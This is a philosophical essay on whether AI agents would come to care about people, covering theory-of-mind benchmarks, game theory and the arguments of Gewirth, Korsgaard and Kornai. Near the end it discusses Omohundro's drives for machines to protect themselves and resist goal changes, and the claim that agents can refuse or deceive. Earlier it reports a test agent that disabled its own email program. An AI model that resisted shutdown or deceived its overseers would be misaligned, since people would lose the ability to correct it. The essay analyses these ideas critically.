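Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others a theory of mind. In *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish predicting others correctly (literal theory of mind) from adapting one's own behaviour to them (functional theory of mind). They point out that an agent may not need an explicit model of others to have a policy that works.

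*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests both abilities on the same 300 tasks, which are set in simulated houses. Nearly all are for teams of two or three agents run by language models. Agents can't enter some rooms, have private information and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent might open a fridge in a room its partner can't enter, and the partner needs to know that it is open. The team passes if the house ends up in the right state. Afterwards, the researchers ask each agent what another agent knows.

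On the harder half of the tasks, none of the seven models tested completed any task three times out of three, though on average they answered 45% of the questions about knowledge correctly. Google's Gemini-Pro got 63.3% of the questions right and succeeded in 6.7% of its attempts. The zero is less surprising than it may seem, because the best success rate for single attempts on these tasks was 8.3%, and at that rate a model would pass three independent attempts in a row about once in 1,700 tasks. When generating the tasks, the researchers also drew nine tenths of their examples from tasks that models had already failed, and stronger models have come out since.

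Juneja and colleagues first checked that agents could complete each task when they shared all the private information, so the difficulty lay mainly in keeping track of who knew what. They attributed 37 of the 40 failures they examined to this difficulty. For example, an agent opened a fridge and didn't tell the partner who needed to know.

In the other half of the tasks, Gemini-Flash succeeded in 42.5% of its attempts but answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly, and Gemini-Pro's figures were similar. So these models sometimes answer questions about what others know without acting on it, and sometimes succeed without being able to answer the questions. Success on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent represents beliefs, although Gemini-Flash and Gemini-Pro may still have had some model of their partners, since an agent can use information that it can't report.

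Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, gave an agent a built-in model of the other agent, or theory of mind. In active inference, an agent picks actions that it expects to satisfy its preferences and reduce its uncertainty. In one experiment, two agents start in opposite corners of a three-by-three grid and have to swap places. Without a theory of mind, both head for the central square, collide and stay permanently stuck. If one of them also plans from the other's point of view, it expects the other to take the centre and goes round. In another experiment, both agents know where one apple is. The agent with a theory of mind leaves it to the other and finds a second apple elsewhere.

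These are single illustrated runs on a tiny grid, and the researchers told the agent what the other wanted. In the swapping task, the agent without a theory of mind was also easy to beat, because it assumed the other was equally likely to make any legal move. A simple record of where the other usually goes might have prevented the collision just as well. The experiment therefore shows that predicting others better than chance helps, but not that the predictions have to be based on their beliefs.

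An agent may also learn to model others without being designed to. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents to make soup with various partners in a version of the video game Overcooked. Some partners were quick at preparing ingredients and others at serving, and the agent could tell its partner which job to do. The agents had no component designed for modelling others, but the researchers could read a partner's speeds from an agent's memory, even for partners it hadn't met in training. This worked much less well when the agent couldn't direct its partner. In a separate experiment, agents that couldn't see their partners made 9.43 soups per episode after training with varied partners, compared with 5.8 after training with only one, and 1.08 for agents without memory.

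This fits Nayebi's conclusion that tasks force an agent to make a distinction only when they test it. The agents learned how fast their partners were because it helped them make soup, but they would have had no reason to learn whether a partner was unhappy.

### A swindler needs the same knowledge as a friend

Even if a job requires a robot to know what people want and believe, it need not make the robot care about them, since a swindler needs that knowledge at least as much as a friend does. Petran and Edelkamp (2026), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, trained an agent to race a rival for food in a foggy maze, where one agent's gain is the other's loss. They added a network that predicted which piece of food the rival was heading for. When training succeeded, the agent with this network collected 95% to 99.9% of an even share. Without it, on the map where food was more scattered,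 the agent collected 77% to 88%. The advantage disappeared when food was plentiful or when the rival just chased the agent. *What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?* (2017) also reports simulations in which agents earned more by considering what their opponents thought about them, both in pure competition and in repeated games where interests partly overlapped.

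Robalino and Robson describe how, when a group of vervet monkeys is losing a fight, one of them sometimes makes the alarm call for a leopard, and all the monkeys scatter. The caller may know that the others fear leopards and be exploiting that fear. Or it may once have made the call by accident during a fight and found that it worked. A monkey can therefore learn this trick without understanding its rivals' fear, and one that does understand can use that knowledge against them.

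It is easy to see why understanding doesn't settle the matter if we write down what an agent might be trying to maximise:

own payoff + w × the other person's payoff.

Everything the agent knows about the other person helps it predict the two payoffs. The weight w is a separate number, which is positive for a friend, zero for a con man and negative for a sadist.

### Would shared machinery make an agent care?

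REE's sixth comparator suggests a reply. If an agent represents the man's harm with the same machinery that makes its own harm matter, perhaps it can't help being moved by his, much as people wince when they see someone else's finger caught in a door.

Researchers have already built agents that share some machinery in this way. Mon-Williams and colleagues mention earlier work by Raileanu and colleagues, in which an agent infers another's goal by finding the one that would best explain the other's behaviour if both had the same policy. In experiments by Pitliya and colleagues, an agent plans for the other agent in much the same way as for itself, but keeps two sets of preferences. It uses the other's preferences to predict what the other will do, and only its own to choose what to do itself. The researchers gave it no preference for avoiding collisions, so it goes round the centre because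 that is how it can reach its own corner. If knocking the other agent aside had cleared the way, the same calculation would have favoured doing that. A chess player likewise looks for her opponent's best move as if it were her own, and does so to beat him.

A designer could share more than the planning, and connect the harm an agent imagines for others to the signal that makes it avoid harm to itself. Harm to others would then move the agent, but sharing a world doesn't require a designer to make that connection. The agent would also have to distinguish others' harm from its own, or it might respond to the man's broken wrist by checking its own wheel. Once it can do that, training can give the two harms different weights. Like REE, the agent might also learn to suppress the signal instead of preventing the harm. Some researchers train networks to represent themselves and others more alike,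 but whether this improves their behavior has to be tested by experiment.

Concern without understanding can also go wrong. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks testing AI agents that had email accounts and control of their own computers. In a dispute about keeping a secret, one agent disabled its email program without properly checking that the secret was gone.

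### Good behaviour for selfish reasons

An agent with no concern for others might still have selfish reasons to treat them well, because they can help or hurt it. Game theorists study this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* gives the most common payoffs as 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

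If the players know how many rounds there will be, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, as *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* points out. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players defect in it. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the start.

Cooperation can be the better choice if there might always be another round. Suppose an agent's partner cooperates until the agent defects, and then defects forever. Here w is the weight of each round relative to the one before, such as the chance that the two will meet again. Cooperating throughout is worth 3 in every round, or 3/(1 − w) in total. Defecting throughout is worth 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, or 5 + w/(1 − w) in total. Cooperation is at least as good if w is 0.5 or more.

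This assumes that the partner can reduce the agent's payoff to 1. A strong agent may lose less. Suppose a delivery firm makes 3 a month from a café by dealing honestly, and 5 in a month when it cheats. The café may then refuse to deal with it. That may reduce the firm's payoff to 1 a month if it has few other customers, but only to 2.9 if a hundred other cafés want its deliveries. If the partner can reduce the agent's payoff to v, cooperating is at least as good for the agent as cheating when w is at least 2/(5 − v).

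| What the agent gets after the partner retaliates | Lowest w at which cooperation pays | Average number of meetings this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 | 21 |
| 3 | Cooperation never pays | – |

In the last row, retaliation leaves the firm no worse off than honest dealing, so it gains by cheating however much it values the future. An agent with this kind of motive has least reason to treat people well when they are weakest. The man on the pavement can do almost nothing to the firm by himself. A large enough court fine would lower what the firm gets after cheating, but then the man's safety depends on someone else being willing and strong enough to punish the firm.

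Even when cooperation benefits both agents, its terms may be unfair. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* describes extortionate strategies, which ensure that any rise in the partner's long-run payoff comes with at least as large a rise in the extortioner's. If the extortioner fixes its gain over mutual defection at three times its partner's, a partner who always cooperates averages about 1.9 and the extortioner about 3.7. The partner can lower the extortioner's payoff by resisting, but doing so also lowers their own. In the experiments reported in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, extortionate programs earned more than generous ones in long games against people who knew they were playing a computer.

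### Choosing what kind of agent to be

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive more from mutual advantage. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that a rational agent should choose a disposition instead of deciding each act by what it would gain. A straightforward maximiser does whatever benefits her most at the time. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, even when she could gain by cheating them. Gauthier assumed that others can judge a person's disposition imperfectly but better than by guessing. They will then often cooperate with a constrained maximiser and refuse to cooperate with a straightforward one, so the constrained maximiser can end up better off even if she never meets anyone twice.

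Suppose everyone an agent meets is a constrained maximiser. If she is one too, and she and a partner recognise each other with probability p and otherwise both defect, her average payoff is 1 + 2p. If she is instead a straightforward maximiser who fools a partner with probability q, her average is 1 + 4q. Constraint gives the higher average if p is more than twice q, which seems a modest requirement. If half the population are straightforward maximisers, who sometimes exploit constrained ones, p has to be more than two and a half times q.

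But here too, the stronger an agent is, the less it gains from being trusted. An agent that gets 2.9 without anyone's cooperation averages 2.9 + 0.1p if it is constrained and 2.9 + 2.1q if it isn't, so the constraint benefits it only if p is more than 21 times q. Even if every partner recognised its honesty, it would do better to be honest only if dishonesty would fool fewer than one partner in 21. An agent that gets 3 on its own gains nothing from being trusted.

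Better understanding could also make dispositions harder to judge, because people who are good at reading others may be good at fooling them. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) models a population in which a single level of sophistication determines both abilities. Under the model's conditions, an outcome that is best for the players jointly is stable only if the gain from cheating is smaller than the effective cost of deception. This effective cost is the cost of extra sophistication divided by the chance that it fools the least sophisticated players. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cheating a cooperator gains 2. If extra sophistication costs 0.5 and works one time in five, the effective cost is 2.5, and cooperation can last. If it works half the time, the effective cost is 1, and cooperation breaks down.

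Peter Danielson tried Gauthier's approach with programmed agents in *Artificial Morality* (1992). His players could check one another's principles before choosing, so each could decide whether to cooperate based on the other's disposition. A conditional cooperator cooperates with anyone who would cooperate with it. Danielson argued that a reciprocal cooperator does better because it also checks whether it needs to cooperate, and defects if the other player would cooperate regardless. Against someone who always cooperates, the conditional cooperator gets 3 and the reciprocal cooperator gets 5.

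Unlike a person, a program can show others its code. But its owner could change the code after they inspect it, and a trained network is much harder to inspect than ordinary code.

Gauthier did limit the strong. Their starting position in a bargain can't include anything they gained by leaving others worse off than if the strong had been absent, so a gangster can't count his loot. But they may keep whatever they can produce alone. Gauthier also accepted that a morality based on mutual advantage leaves out animals and people too severely disabled to offer anything in return. Alan Gewirth and Christine Korsgaard looked instead for obligations that an agent takes on simply by acting, regardless of how much others can help or harm it.

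## Can obligations to others be derived from agency itself?

Alan Gewirth and Christine Korsgaard argued that anyone who acts is already committed to respecting other agents, and contradicts herself if she harms them. If this argument for necessity by commitment works, it needs no axiom about love or the value of existence, such as REE's, because agents make the value judgement themselves whenever they act.

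### From "I need this" to "I have a right to this"

Gewirth, an American philosopher, set out his argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978). Suppose the man with the walking stick is on his way to the chemist's. Gewirth thinks he must reason roughly as follows:

1. I am going to the chemist's voluntarily, for a purpose of my own.
2. That purpose is good, at least in the sense that I value it enough to act on it.
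3. I need freedom and well-being to act on any purpose at all.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
5. I therefore have a right to them, so other people ought not to interfere with them.
6. I have this right because I am an agent with purposes, so every such agent has it.

Gewirth concludes that agents must respect the freedom and well-being of the people they affect as well as their own, which he calls the Principle of Generic Consistency. These goods are "generic" because every purpose requires them. A pianist needs a piano to give a concert, but she needs to be alive and unconfined to do anything. *Reason and Morality* leaves some doubt about why she should claim a right to what all agents need instead of what she needs for her concert. According to *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights*, Gewirth's concept of prudence requires her to identify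 with the role of a generic agent, which gives her a valid reason to claim rights to freedom and well-being.

The first four steps are the least disputed. They don't require the man's purpose to be morally good, and a burglar values the contents of your safe in the same way. Most critics object to the fifth step. A chess player may need her opponent to blunder to win, but that need doesn't give her a right to the blunder.

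Gewirth replies that the man can't coherently deny having the right. If he denied it, he would have to accept that other people may take away his freedom and well-being. That would contradict his own view that he must have them, since he can't act without them.

These two thoughts conflict only if "must" and "may" belong to the same set of rules. A boxer can believe that he must keep his guard up to win and also accept that his opponent may try to knock it down. Bernard Williams similarly argued in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that someone who makes no rule against interference hasn't given permission for it, because he may not be making rules for other people at all. Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *After Virtue* (1981) that nobody can claim a right without social rules about entitlement, just as nobody can cash a cheque in a society without money.

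The sixth step has its own difficulty. In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth explains that the right in step 5 is only prudential, because the man claims it to serve his own purposes. It becomes moral when he sees that the same reasoning applies to everyone. Andrew Chitty objects that a prudential claim can't be extended this way. A goalkeeper has good reason to want every shot at his net to miss. He can agree that the opposing goalkeeper has equally good reason to want shots at her net to miss, and still tell his own team to aim well.

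Beyleveld and Bos (2009), in *The Foundational Role of the Principal of Instrumental Reason in Gewirth's Argument*, reply that the argument rests on logic rather than prudence. An agent has to consider what it needs only because anyone who acts has to reason about means and ends, which they regard as a requirement of logic. Since logic comes before prudence, they argue, an agent must grant the right to others even if prudence recommends otherwise.

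Gewirth's defenders also argue that an agent cannot claim the right only for himself. Suppose someone claims it because his name is Arthur. He would then have to accept that he would lose it by changing his name. But he would still be an agent who needed freedom, so by step 5 he would still have to claim the right. His agency must therefore be the reason he has it, and he must accept that other agents have it too.

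That is a good answer to Arthur, but the goalkeeper wants shots to miss because the net is his, not because of his name. Every goalkeeper has the same sort of reason about a different net. Extending this reasoning to everyone shows that each person has a need. It shows that each has a right only if step 5 has already turned needs into rights, so step 6 can't be used to defend step 5.

Beyleveld (1991) classified the criticisms of Gewirth's argument and attributed the resistance to misunderstanding. In *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights*, Beyleveld (2011) acknowledged "widespread scepticism" and offered a more modest argument. He argued that if Gewirth is right about what agents need, anyone who already accepts that human beings are equal in dignity and rights must interpret those rights in line with Gewirth's principle. This argument is easier to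 believe, but it assumes that people have equal rights.

### What a computer has checked

Logicians can settle part of this dispute by writing the argument in a formal language and having a computer check it. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018) did this in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* with Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones. They first proved that every agent must accept "I have a right to my freedom and well-being". In April 2019 they added a proof that every agent must accept that all agents have this right. Their 2019 paper, *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, reports that an ordinary laptop can check the whole argument in under a second.

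They showed that the conclusion follows from their axioms and that the axioms don't contradict one another. To rule out a contradiction, they only needed one example of an imaginary universe in which all the axioms are true, and they used a program to find it. That universe has two possible worlds and one inhabitant, so it contains nobody else to whom the inhabitant could have obligations.

The proof uses nine axioms in addition to the rules of the logic. Gewirth hadn't stated all of them, and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add these four to make the argument valid:

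| Added premise | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Anyone who is an agent is an agent from every point of view | Agents can recognise one another |
| If something is possible and necessarily good for an agent, it ought to be so | A need becomes an obligation |
| If something ought to be so, it ought to be possible | The obligation covers the conditions for meeting it |
| Somebody is interfering with a state of affairs exactly when that state isn't possible | "It ought to be possible" becomes "nobody ought to interfere" |

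Most of the argument's ethical content is in the second premise. *Theory GewirthArgument*, the commentary on the proof, describes it as the weakest assumption that could be found to make the proof work. It applies only to things that an agent must regard as good almost by definition, so wanting an ice cream doesn't oblige anyone to provide one. But the premise moves from what is good for a particular agent to an "ought" that isn't relative to anyone. An agent who accepts it has already accepted the disputed step from "I need this" to "others ought not to interfere with my having it".

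The premise also applies to every agent from the start, so the man has to accept that whatever is necessarily good for *you* ought to be so. This is why the proof can extend the right to everybody without any further moral principle. An egoist would accept the premise only about himself, if at all. He wouldn't be making a logical mistake, since logic alone doesn't guarantee the premise, which is why Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add it.

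The proof's premise about interference oddly implies that if an incurable disease that nobody caused makes well-being impossible for a man, somebody is interfering with him. The proof needs some link between what is possible for him and what other people do, but this premise attributes every such misfortune to interference.

A valid argument can have a false conclusion if one of its premises is false. Isabelle would accept a proof that herrings can sing, given the premises that all fish can sing and that herrings are fish. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say they don't aim to defend Gewirth's theory. They made his assumptions easy to find, which helps his critics as much as his supporters.

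### Getting an "ought" from an "is"

Hume's law is the claim that factual premises never entail a normative conclusion. If it is true, nobody can prove that we have obligations to others without using a normative premise. Philosophers named it after David Hume, who remarked in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality move from what is to what ought to be without explaining how.

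In 1960 the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior published a counterexample to Hume's law. Tea-drinking is common in England. It follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot, since an "either-or" statement is true whenever one half of it is. If this either-or statement is normative, we have derived it from a fact, and Hume's law is false. If it is factual, we can combine it with another factual premise, that tea-drinking is *not* common in England. Together they entail that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, so Hume's law is false in this case too.

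Gillian Russell has shown how to escape this dilemma, first with Greg Restall in *Barriers to Implication* (2010) and later in *Barriers to Entailment* (2023). In the simplest version, we imagine changing what people ought to do while leaving every other fact alone. A statement is descriptive if no such change can affect its truth, and normative if, whenever it is true, some such change would make it false.

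A normative conclusion can't follow from descriptive premises that are all true. We could change what people ought to do so that the conclusion became false while the premises stayed true. The only exception is a set of premises that can't all be true together, because anything follows from a contradiction.

Prior's either-or statement is neither descriptive nor normative by these definitions. In a country of tea-drinkers it is true whatever people ought to do, but elsewhere its truth depends on what they ought to do to New Zealanders. Neither half of his dilemma therefore derives a normative conclusion from purely descriptive premises. Russell finds similar barriers in other subjects. For example, no list of white swans entails that all swans are white, because adding a black swan to the world would make that conclusion false while everything on the list stayed true.

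"This man has a right to walk to the chemist's" is normative, so any valid argument for it needs at least one premise that isn't descriptive. A better proof of Gewirth's principle could make that premise more plausible, but couldn't remove the need for it. This doesn't rule out moral knowledge, since the premise might be obviously true.

Gewirth would reply that he starts from the man's own judgement that his purpose is good, not from facts about the man. This is fair, but it changes what he can conclude. Someone who believes that the moon is made of cheese is committed to believing that it contains milk, but it doesn't follow that the moon contains milk. Likewise, Gewirth's argument could establish at most that agents must *think* that others have rights, unless something more shows that they would be right to think so.

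### Korsgaard on what acting involves

Korsgaard thinks we can find this something more by looking closely at what it is to act. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she starts from people's ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether to follow it. They need a reason to decide either way, and they get such reasons from what she calls practical identities, the descriptions under which they value themselves. A nurse may stay late with a frightened patient because she would think less of herself as a nurse if she left.

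The nurse could give up nursing, but Korsgaard argues that if she gave up every identity of this kind, she would have no reason to do anything. She needs some identity because she is a reflective being, and Korsgaard calls this reflective nature her humanity. Therefore, if she values anything, she must value her own humanity.

To derive obligations to others, Korsgaard argues that reasons are public, much as the meanings of words are. If you are tormenting a stranger and he asks how you would like it if someone did that to you, you understand that he is giving you a reason to stop, and you can't hear his words as mere noise. However, a torturer may understand this perfectly and carry on, because he takes it as the stranger's reason, not his own. Korsgaard also points to everyday cases, such as a teacher and a student who each take the other's commitments into account when finding a time to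 meet, but in that case both of them want the meeting.

G. A. Cohen, replying in the same book, described a Mafioso who lives by a code of honour. If practical identities create obligations, the Mafioso seems to be obligated to kill when the code requires it. Korsgaard accepted that his obligation was real in a sense, but held that the Mafioso would have to give up the code if he reflected far enough, because it conflicts with valuing humanity. This answer depends on the argument that valuing his own humanity commits him to valuing other people's.

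In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard relies more on the purpose of action. A house is supposed to provide shelter, so one with a leaking roof is bad by a standard that applies to all houses. In her view, an action is supposed to come from the agent as a whole instead of from whichever desire is strongest. She argues that people unify themselves by acting on principles, that only principles they could will as laws for everyone can unify them fully, and that a bad action is therefore defective *as an action*. But some wicked people seem very unified. A gang boss who has planned every day for thirty years around getting richer may be less divided than a kind man who can never make up his mind.

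### Why be an agent?

David Enoch raised a more general problem in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Even if Korsgaard is right that nobody counts as an agent without aiming to unify himself, someone could reply that he is happy to be a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks that aim and performs "shmactions" instead of actions. Enoch compares this with chess. Perhaps someone who isn't trying to checkmate her opponent isn't really playing chess, but this gives her a reason to try for checkmate only if she has a reason to play.

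Luca Ferrero answered in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (2009) that agency differs from chess because nobody can question it from the outside. A chess player can stop and ask whether to finish the game, and she does so as an agent with other things to do. But asking whether to be an agent, and weighing the reasons, is itself an exercise of agency. Even someone who decides to stop being an agent, perhaps by taking a drug that will leave her in a permanent stupor, makes that decision as an agent. So anyone who asks Enoch's question has already accepted the standards they are questioning.

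In *Shmagency Revisited* (2011), Enoch replied that being unable to escape something doesn't give it authority. If guards forced a prisoner to play chess every day for life, he still might have no reason to want checkmate. Enoch also denied that his objection needs a real shmagent to raise it. An ordinary agent can ask whether the standards she can't help using are worth obeying, and pointing out that she is using them when she asks doesn't answer her question.

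Ferrero seems right that nobody can deliberate from outside agency. But this helps Korsgaard only if the agency we can't escape already includes morality, and Ferrero's argument requires only that people weigh reasons and choose, which a con man also does. If Korsgaard adds more to the definition of an agent, such as acting only on principles that everyone could share, the con man can accept that he is a "shmagent", who weighs reasons and chooses but doesn't meet the added requirement, and go on conning people.

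An engineer can also decide from outside whether something will be an agent, which no person can do for themselves. She could build a robot that plans routes and delivers dinners but has no aim of unifying itself. Ferrero could reply that she is deliberating as an agent when she designs it, but any obligations that follow from this would be hers and not the robot's.

### Binding machines with a proof

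András Kornai, a Hungarian computer scientist, hopes that Gewirth's argument will bind machines anyway. In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, Kornai (2014) wants ethics to limit machines the way geometry does. Squaring the circle with ruler and compass is impossible, even for an artificial general intelligence (AGI), however clever it becomes. He asks only for a principle strong enough to prevent catastrophe, not for a complete account of human values.

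Kornai sets a demanding safety standard of no more than one error in 10⁶⁴ logical operations. No physical lock could be that reliable, so he turns to mathematics. But he estimates that at least one in a million papers in mathematics and physics contains a serious mistake. Gewirth's full argument takes 380 pages, which leaves a lot of room for errors, so Kornai proposes that researchers turn it into a proof that a computer could check.

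The comparison with geometry is limited because no machine can square the circle, but one can violate Gewirth's principle and succeed in hurting people. The worst consequence for the machine is that it holds inconsistent beliefs. Kornai acknowledges this problem, noting that the pain of contradicting oneself is "relatively mild" and that people live with it all the time. He also worries that machines might not recognise humans as agents, just as people have often denied that their enemies were fully human.

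He therefore hopes for a further theorem showing that any system of logic that could prove more than a system containing Gewirth's argument could also prove that argument. Machines that rejected the principle would then be weaker reasoners and would lose out to machines that accepted it. He describes these remarks as speculative. Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) develop the same hope in *Safety without alignment*. They argue that a machine's alignment with human values may fade as it evolves, whereas competition will make it more rational, so it is safer to tie its ethics to its rationality. They propose to start with theorem-proving programs that run in a sandbox, isolated from the outside world.

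The computer-checked version of Gewirth's argument makes this plan look harder. Kornai wanted a derivation that relied on no axioms beyond logic, but Fuenmayor and Benzmüller needed nine. A machine could reject the premise that turns needs into obligations without becoming a weaker reasoner, since it could still prove every theorem in geometry. A machine might also accept the whole proof and ignore it when choosing what to do, just as many people keep smoking even though they can explain why they should stop.

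### Kant's test as a program

Taylor Olson's *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) starts instead from Immanuel Kant's test, which tells people to act only on plans they could will as a universal law. Olson expresses the test in a logic called the Formula of the Universal Law Logic (FULL). He uses an interpretation that Korsgaard has defended, under which a plan is wrong if it would stop working once everyone with the same purpose followed it.

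FULL starts with an action and its purpose, such as "Karli will make a false promise to Jan in order to get money to travel". It replaces the particular people with variables to get a universal law, under which everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to somebody. It then assumes that Karli wills both this law and her own plan, and looks for a contradiction. Olson works through three plans:

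| Plan | Facts that FULL needs | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Make a false promise to get travel money | Somebody else wants travel money; people believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones | The promise both gets Karli the money and doesn't |
| Murder a rival to get a job and keep it | Somebody else wants the job; murder secures a job only if nobody is murdering the murderer | The murder both secures the job and doesn't |
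| Never help anyone, in order to have more leisure | Everyone wants leisure; nobody can live without help; only the living can will anything | Karli is both alive and not alive |

FULL can reach these verdicts without a list of forbidden actions. It can also distinguish a surgeon from a murderer, though both cut someone with a knife, because it evaluates the purpose as well as the action. If every surgeon cut willing patients to save their lives, the operations would still work.

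However, the verdicts depend heavily on the facts supplied. Olson assumes that a single false promise anywhere would stop everyone from believing any promise to repay. On this assumption, an honest promise to repay wouldn't get Karli the money either in a world with one liar, so FULL would forbid it too. Olson recognises that promising survives occasional abuse, and plans to add terms such as "most" and "few".

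A harder problem is that a harmful plan may still work when everybody follows it. Suppose our delivery robot squeezes past pedestrians to deliver dinners on time. If every delivery robot did this, some people would fall and get hurt, but the dinners would still arrive on time. FULL would find no contradiction and would permit the plan, unless somebody added another fact, such as that the city would ban the robots. The test is good at catching cheats, who rely on other people not doing the same, but it isn't designed to detect injuries.

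Even the duty to help depends on Karli's inability to live without help, so an agent that needed nobody would avoid the contradiction. Karli herself can satisfy the duty, as FULL derives it, by helping just one person. Olson points out that FULL might permit the murder if we described the plan as destroying a collection of cells, and accepts that choosing the right description may take moral judgement.

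He also calls Kant's test a moral axiom rather than claiming to derive it from facts about agency. He bases it on the idea that nobody should make an exception of herself. This has the advantage that programmers can see exactly what they are assuming, but someone who is happy to be an exception can reject the axiom.

### Would well-informed reasoners agree?

A machine might come to care about people even if not caring would involve no contradiction. Michele Campolo argues that for any conscious agent, there is some knowledge that would make it act morally. This claim is about what would motivate agents, so evidence about real agents could count for or against it.

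The argument starts with agents that can feel good or bad. True beliefs usually help such an agent get what it wants, so it tends to learn to reason well. When it reasons about itself, it notices that severe suffering seems to matter more than almost anything else. It then realises that other beings can suffer in the same way, and their suffering seems to matter too.

Campolo supports the last step with a thought experiment. You learn that you will suffer badly unless you press a button, so you press it. Then you learn that a stranger will suffer unless you press it. You will feel no guilt or pity if you do nothing. Campolo suggests that if you would still press the button, reasoning has moved you, and it could move a rational machine in the same way.

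But you might press the button because you already care about strangers. Your values can guide a choice even when you won't feel anything afterward. People buy life insurance for their families, for example, though they won't be there to feel relieved when it pays out. Someone who had never cared about strangers could understand every fact about their suffering and still not press the button.

Campolo also points out that most religions and philosophies treat suffering as important. The agreement is impressive, but these traditions all come from human beings, who share an evolutionary history and nearly always grow up depending on others. Campolo admits that the argument is speculative, and would like somebody to build a relatively unbiased machine and see what it concludes. Its conclusions would be better evidence than a survey of philosophers, but they would be hard to obtain, because a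 machine that learned from human writing would have read much about what people value.

### Does an AI system have purposes of its own?

Gewirth's argument applies only to agents that choose their purposes and value them. Kornai (2025) explains who qualifies in his lecture slides *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations* by comparing video game players, who can set their own goals, with non-player characters, who can't. He thinks players are easy to detect because they have to declare themselves, and that a machine binds itself to Gewirth's principle as soon as it admits that it can reason and set its own goals. He adds that developers generally train language models not to admit this.

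What a system says about having goals is poor evidence when developers have trained it in what to say. Training a model to claim or deny having goals doesn't change whether it has any, and a recorded message could contain the same claim.

Kornai's earlier account of free will is also too broad. He counts any machine as free in the relevant sense if it computes nondeterministically, which means roughly that its rules allow more than one next step. A music player on shuffle seems to meet this condition, but it would be odd to say that it has obligations to us.

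Somebody else gave the delivery robot its purpose of delivering dinners, but people also get many of their purposes from parents and employers, so this needn't disqualify it from Gewirth's argument. Whether the robot regards its purpose as good depends on what "regards as good" means. According to *Theory GewirthArgument*, one reading Gewirth allows is that the agent is motivated to achieve the purpose. The robot may satisfy that, but so may a chess program, and it is hard to see why being set up to pursue something would commit a machine to thinking that anyone *ought* to let it.

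The robot has more trouble with the third step, where it is supposed to see its own freedom and well-being as necessary for any purpose. If it wants the dinner to arrive, that can still happen after its wheel breaks, because another robot can take over. It needs a working wheel only to make the delivery itself, which its purpose doesn't require. Some human purposes are like this. For example, a dying mother may be content as long as somebody brings up her children. An agent whose purposes were all of this kind would have no reason to regard its own freedom as a necessary good. It would then have no right to claim for itself, and so none to extend to the man on the pavement.

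It may be unclear who "I" refers to in Gewirth's steps. A developer can run thousands of copies of one model at once, and Kornai acknowledges that a loose coalition of machines might deny that there is any single "I" that the argument applies to.

Engineers could try to build a machine that met all the premises, with purposes of its own and a strong interest in its freedom. If Gewirth were correct, the machine would have rights as well as duties. Kornai accepts this and concludes that people would have to grant such machines human rights. An owner could then not justify switching one off just because a cheaper model was available.

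## Could the same method derive dangerous structures?

Gewirth and Korsgaard hoped to show that agency commits us to respecting other people. Other writers have also started from premises about agency, but concluded that capable machines will tend to protect themselves from us.

### Drives that nobody programmed

Suppose a robot's only goal is to play good chess. If its owner turns it off, it will play no more chess, so it has a reason to stop her, even though nobody programmed it to value its own existence. Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) uses this kind of reasoning to argue that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will try to improve themselves, stop anyone changing their goals, protect themselves and acquire resources, because these "drives" help with almost any goal. In a talk about the paper, Omohundro predicted that powerful systems would "converge on a particular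 architecture". Golden makes a similar claim for REE, but Omohundro's architecture doesn't include love.

The chess argument works only if the robot knows what the switch does, can do something about it, and has no stronger reason to let its owner use it. A robot that also wanted to do as its owner asked would have to weigh that against playing chess. Omohundro allows for this, since he expects the drives only where designers haven't explicitly counteracted them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) similarly describes them as tendencies that a system will act on unless something contradicts them.

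*A structural account of agency, with implications for alignment*, a post by an independent writer, derives a different unwelcome trait, the ability to refuse or deceive. A driver must notice when following the planned route no longer means staying safely on the road. The post argues that an agent able to notice this can also notice when an instruction no longer serves its purpose, so it will be able to refuse or deceive. It also argues that training can influence when the agent does so, but can't remove the ability.

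The step from checking roads to questioning instructions is doubtful, because a car could check its route against its cameras without representing anybody's intentions. A system that can refuse orders also won't necessarily do so often, and we would want a delivery robot to refuse an order to run someone over. The writer accepts that most current AI systems don't meet the post's conditions for agency.

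### Counting reward functions

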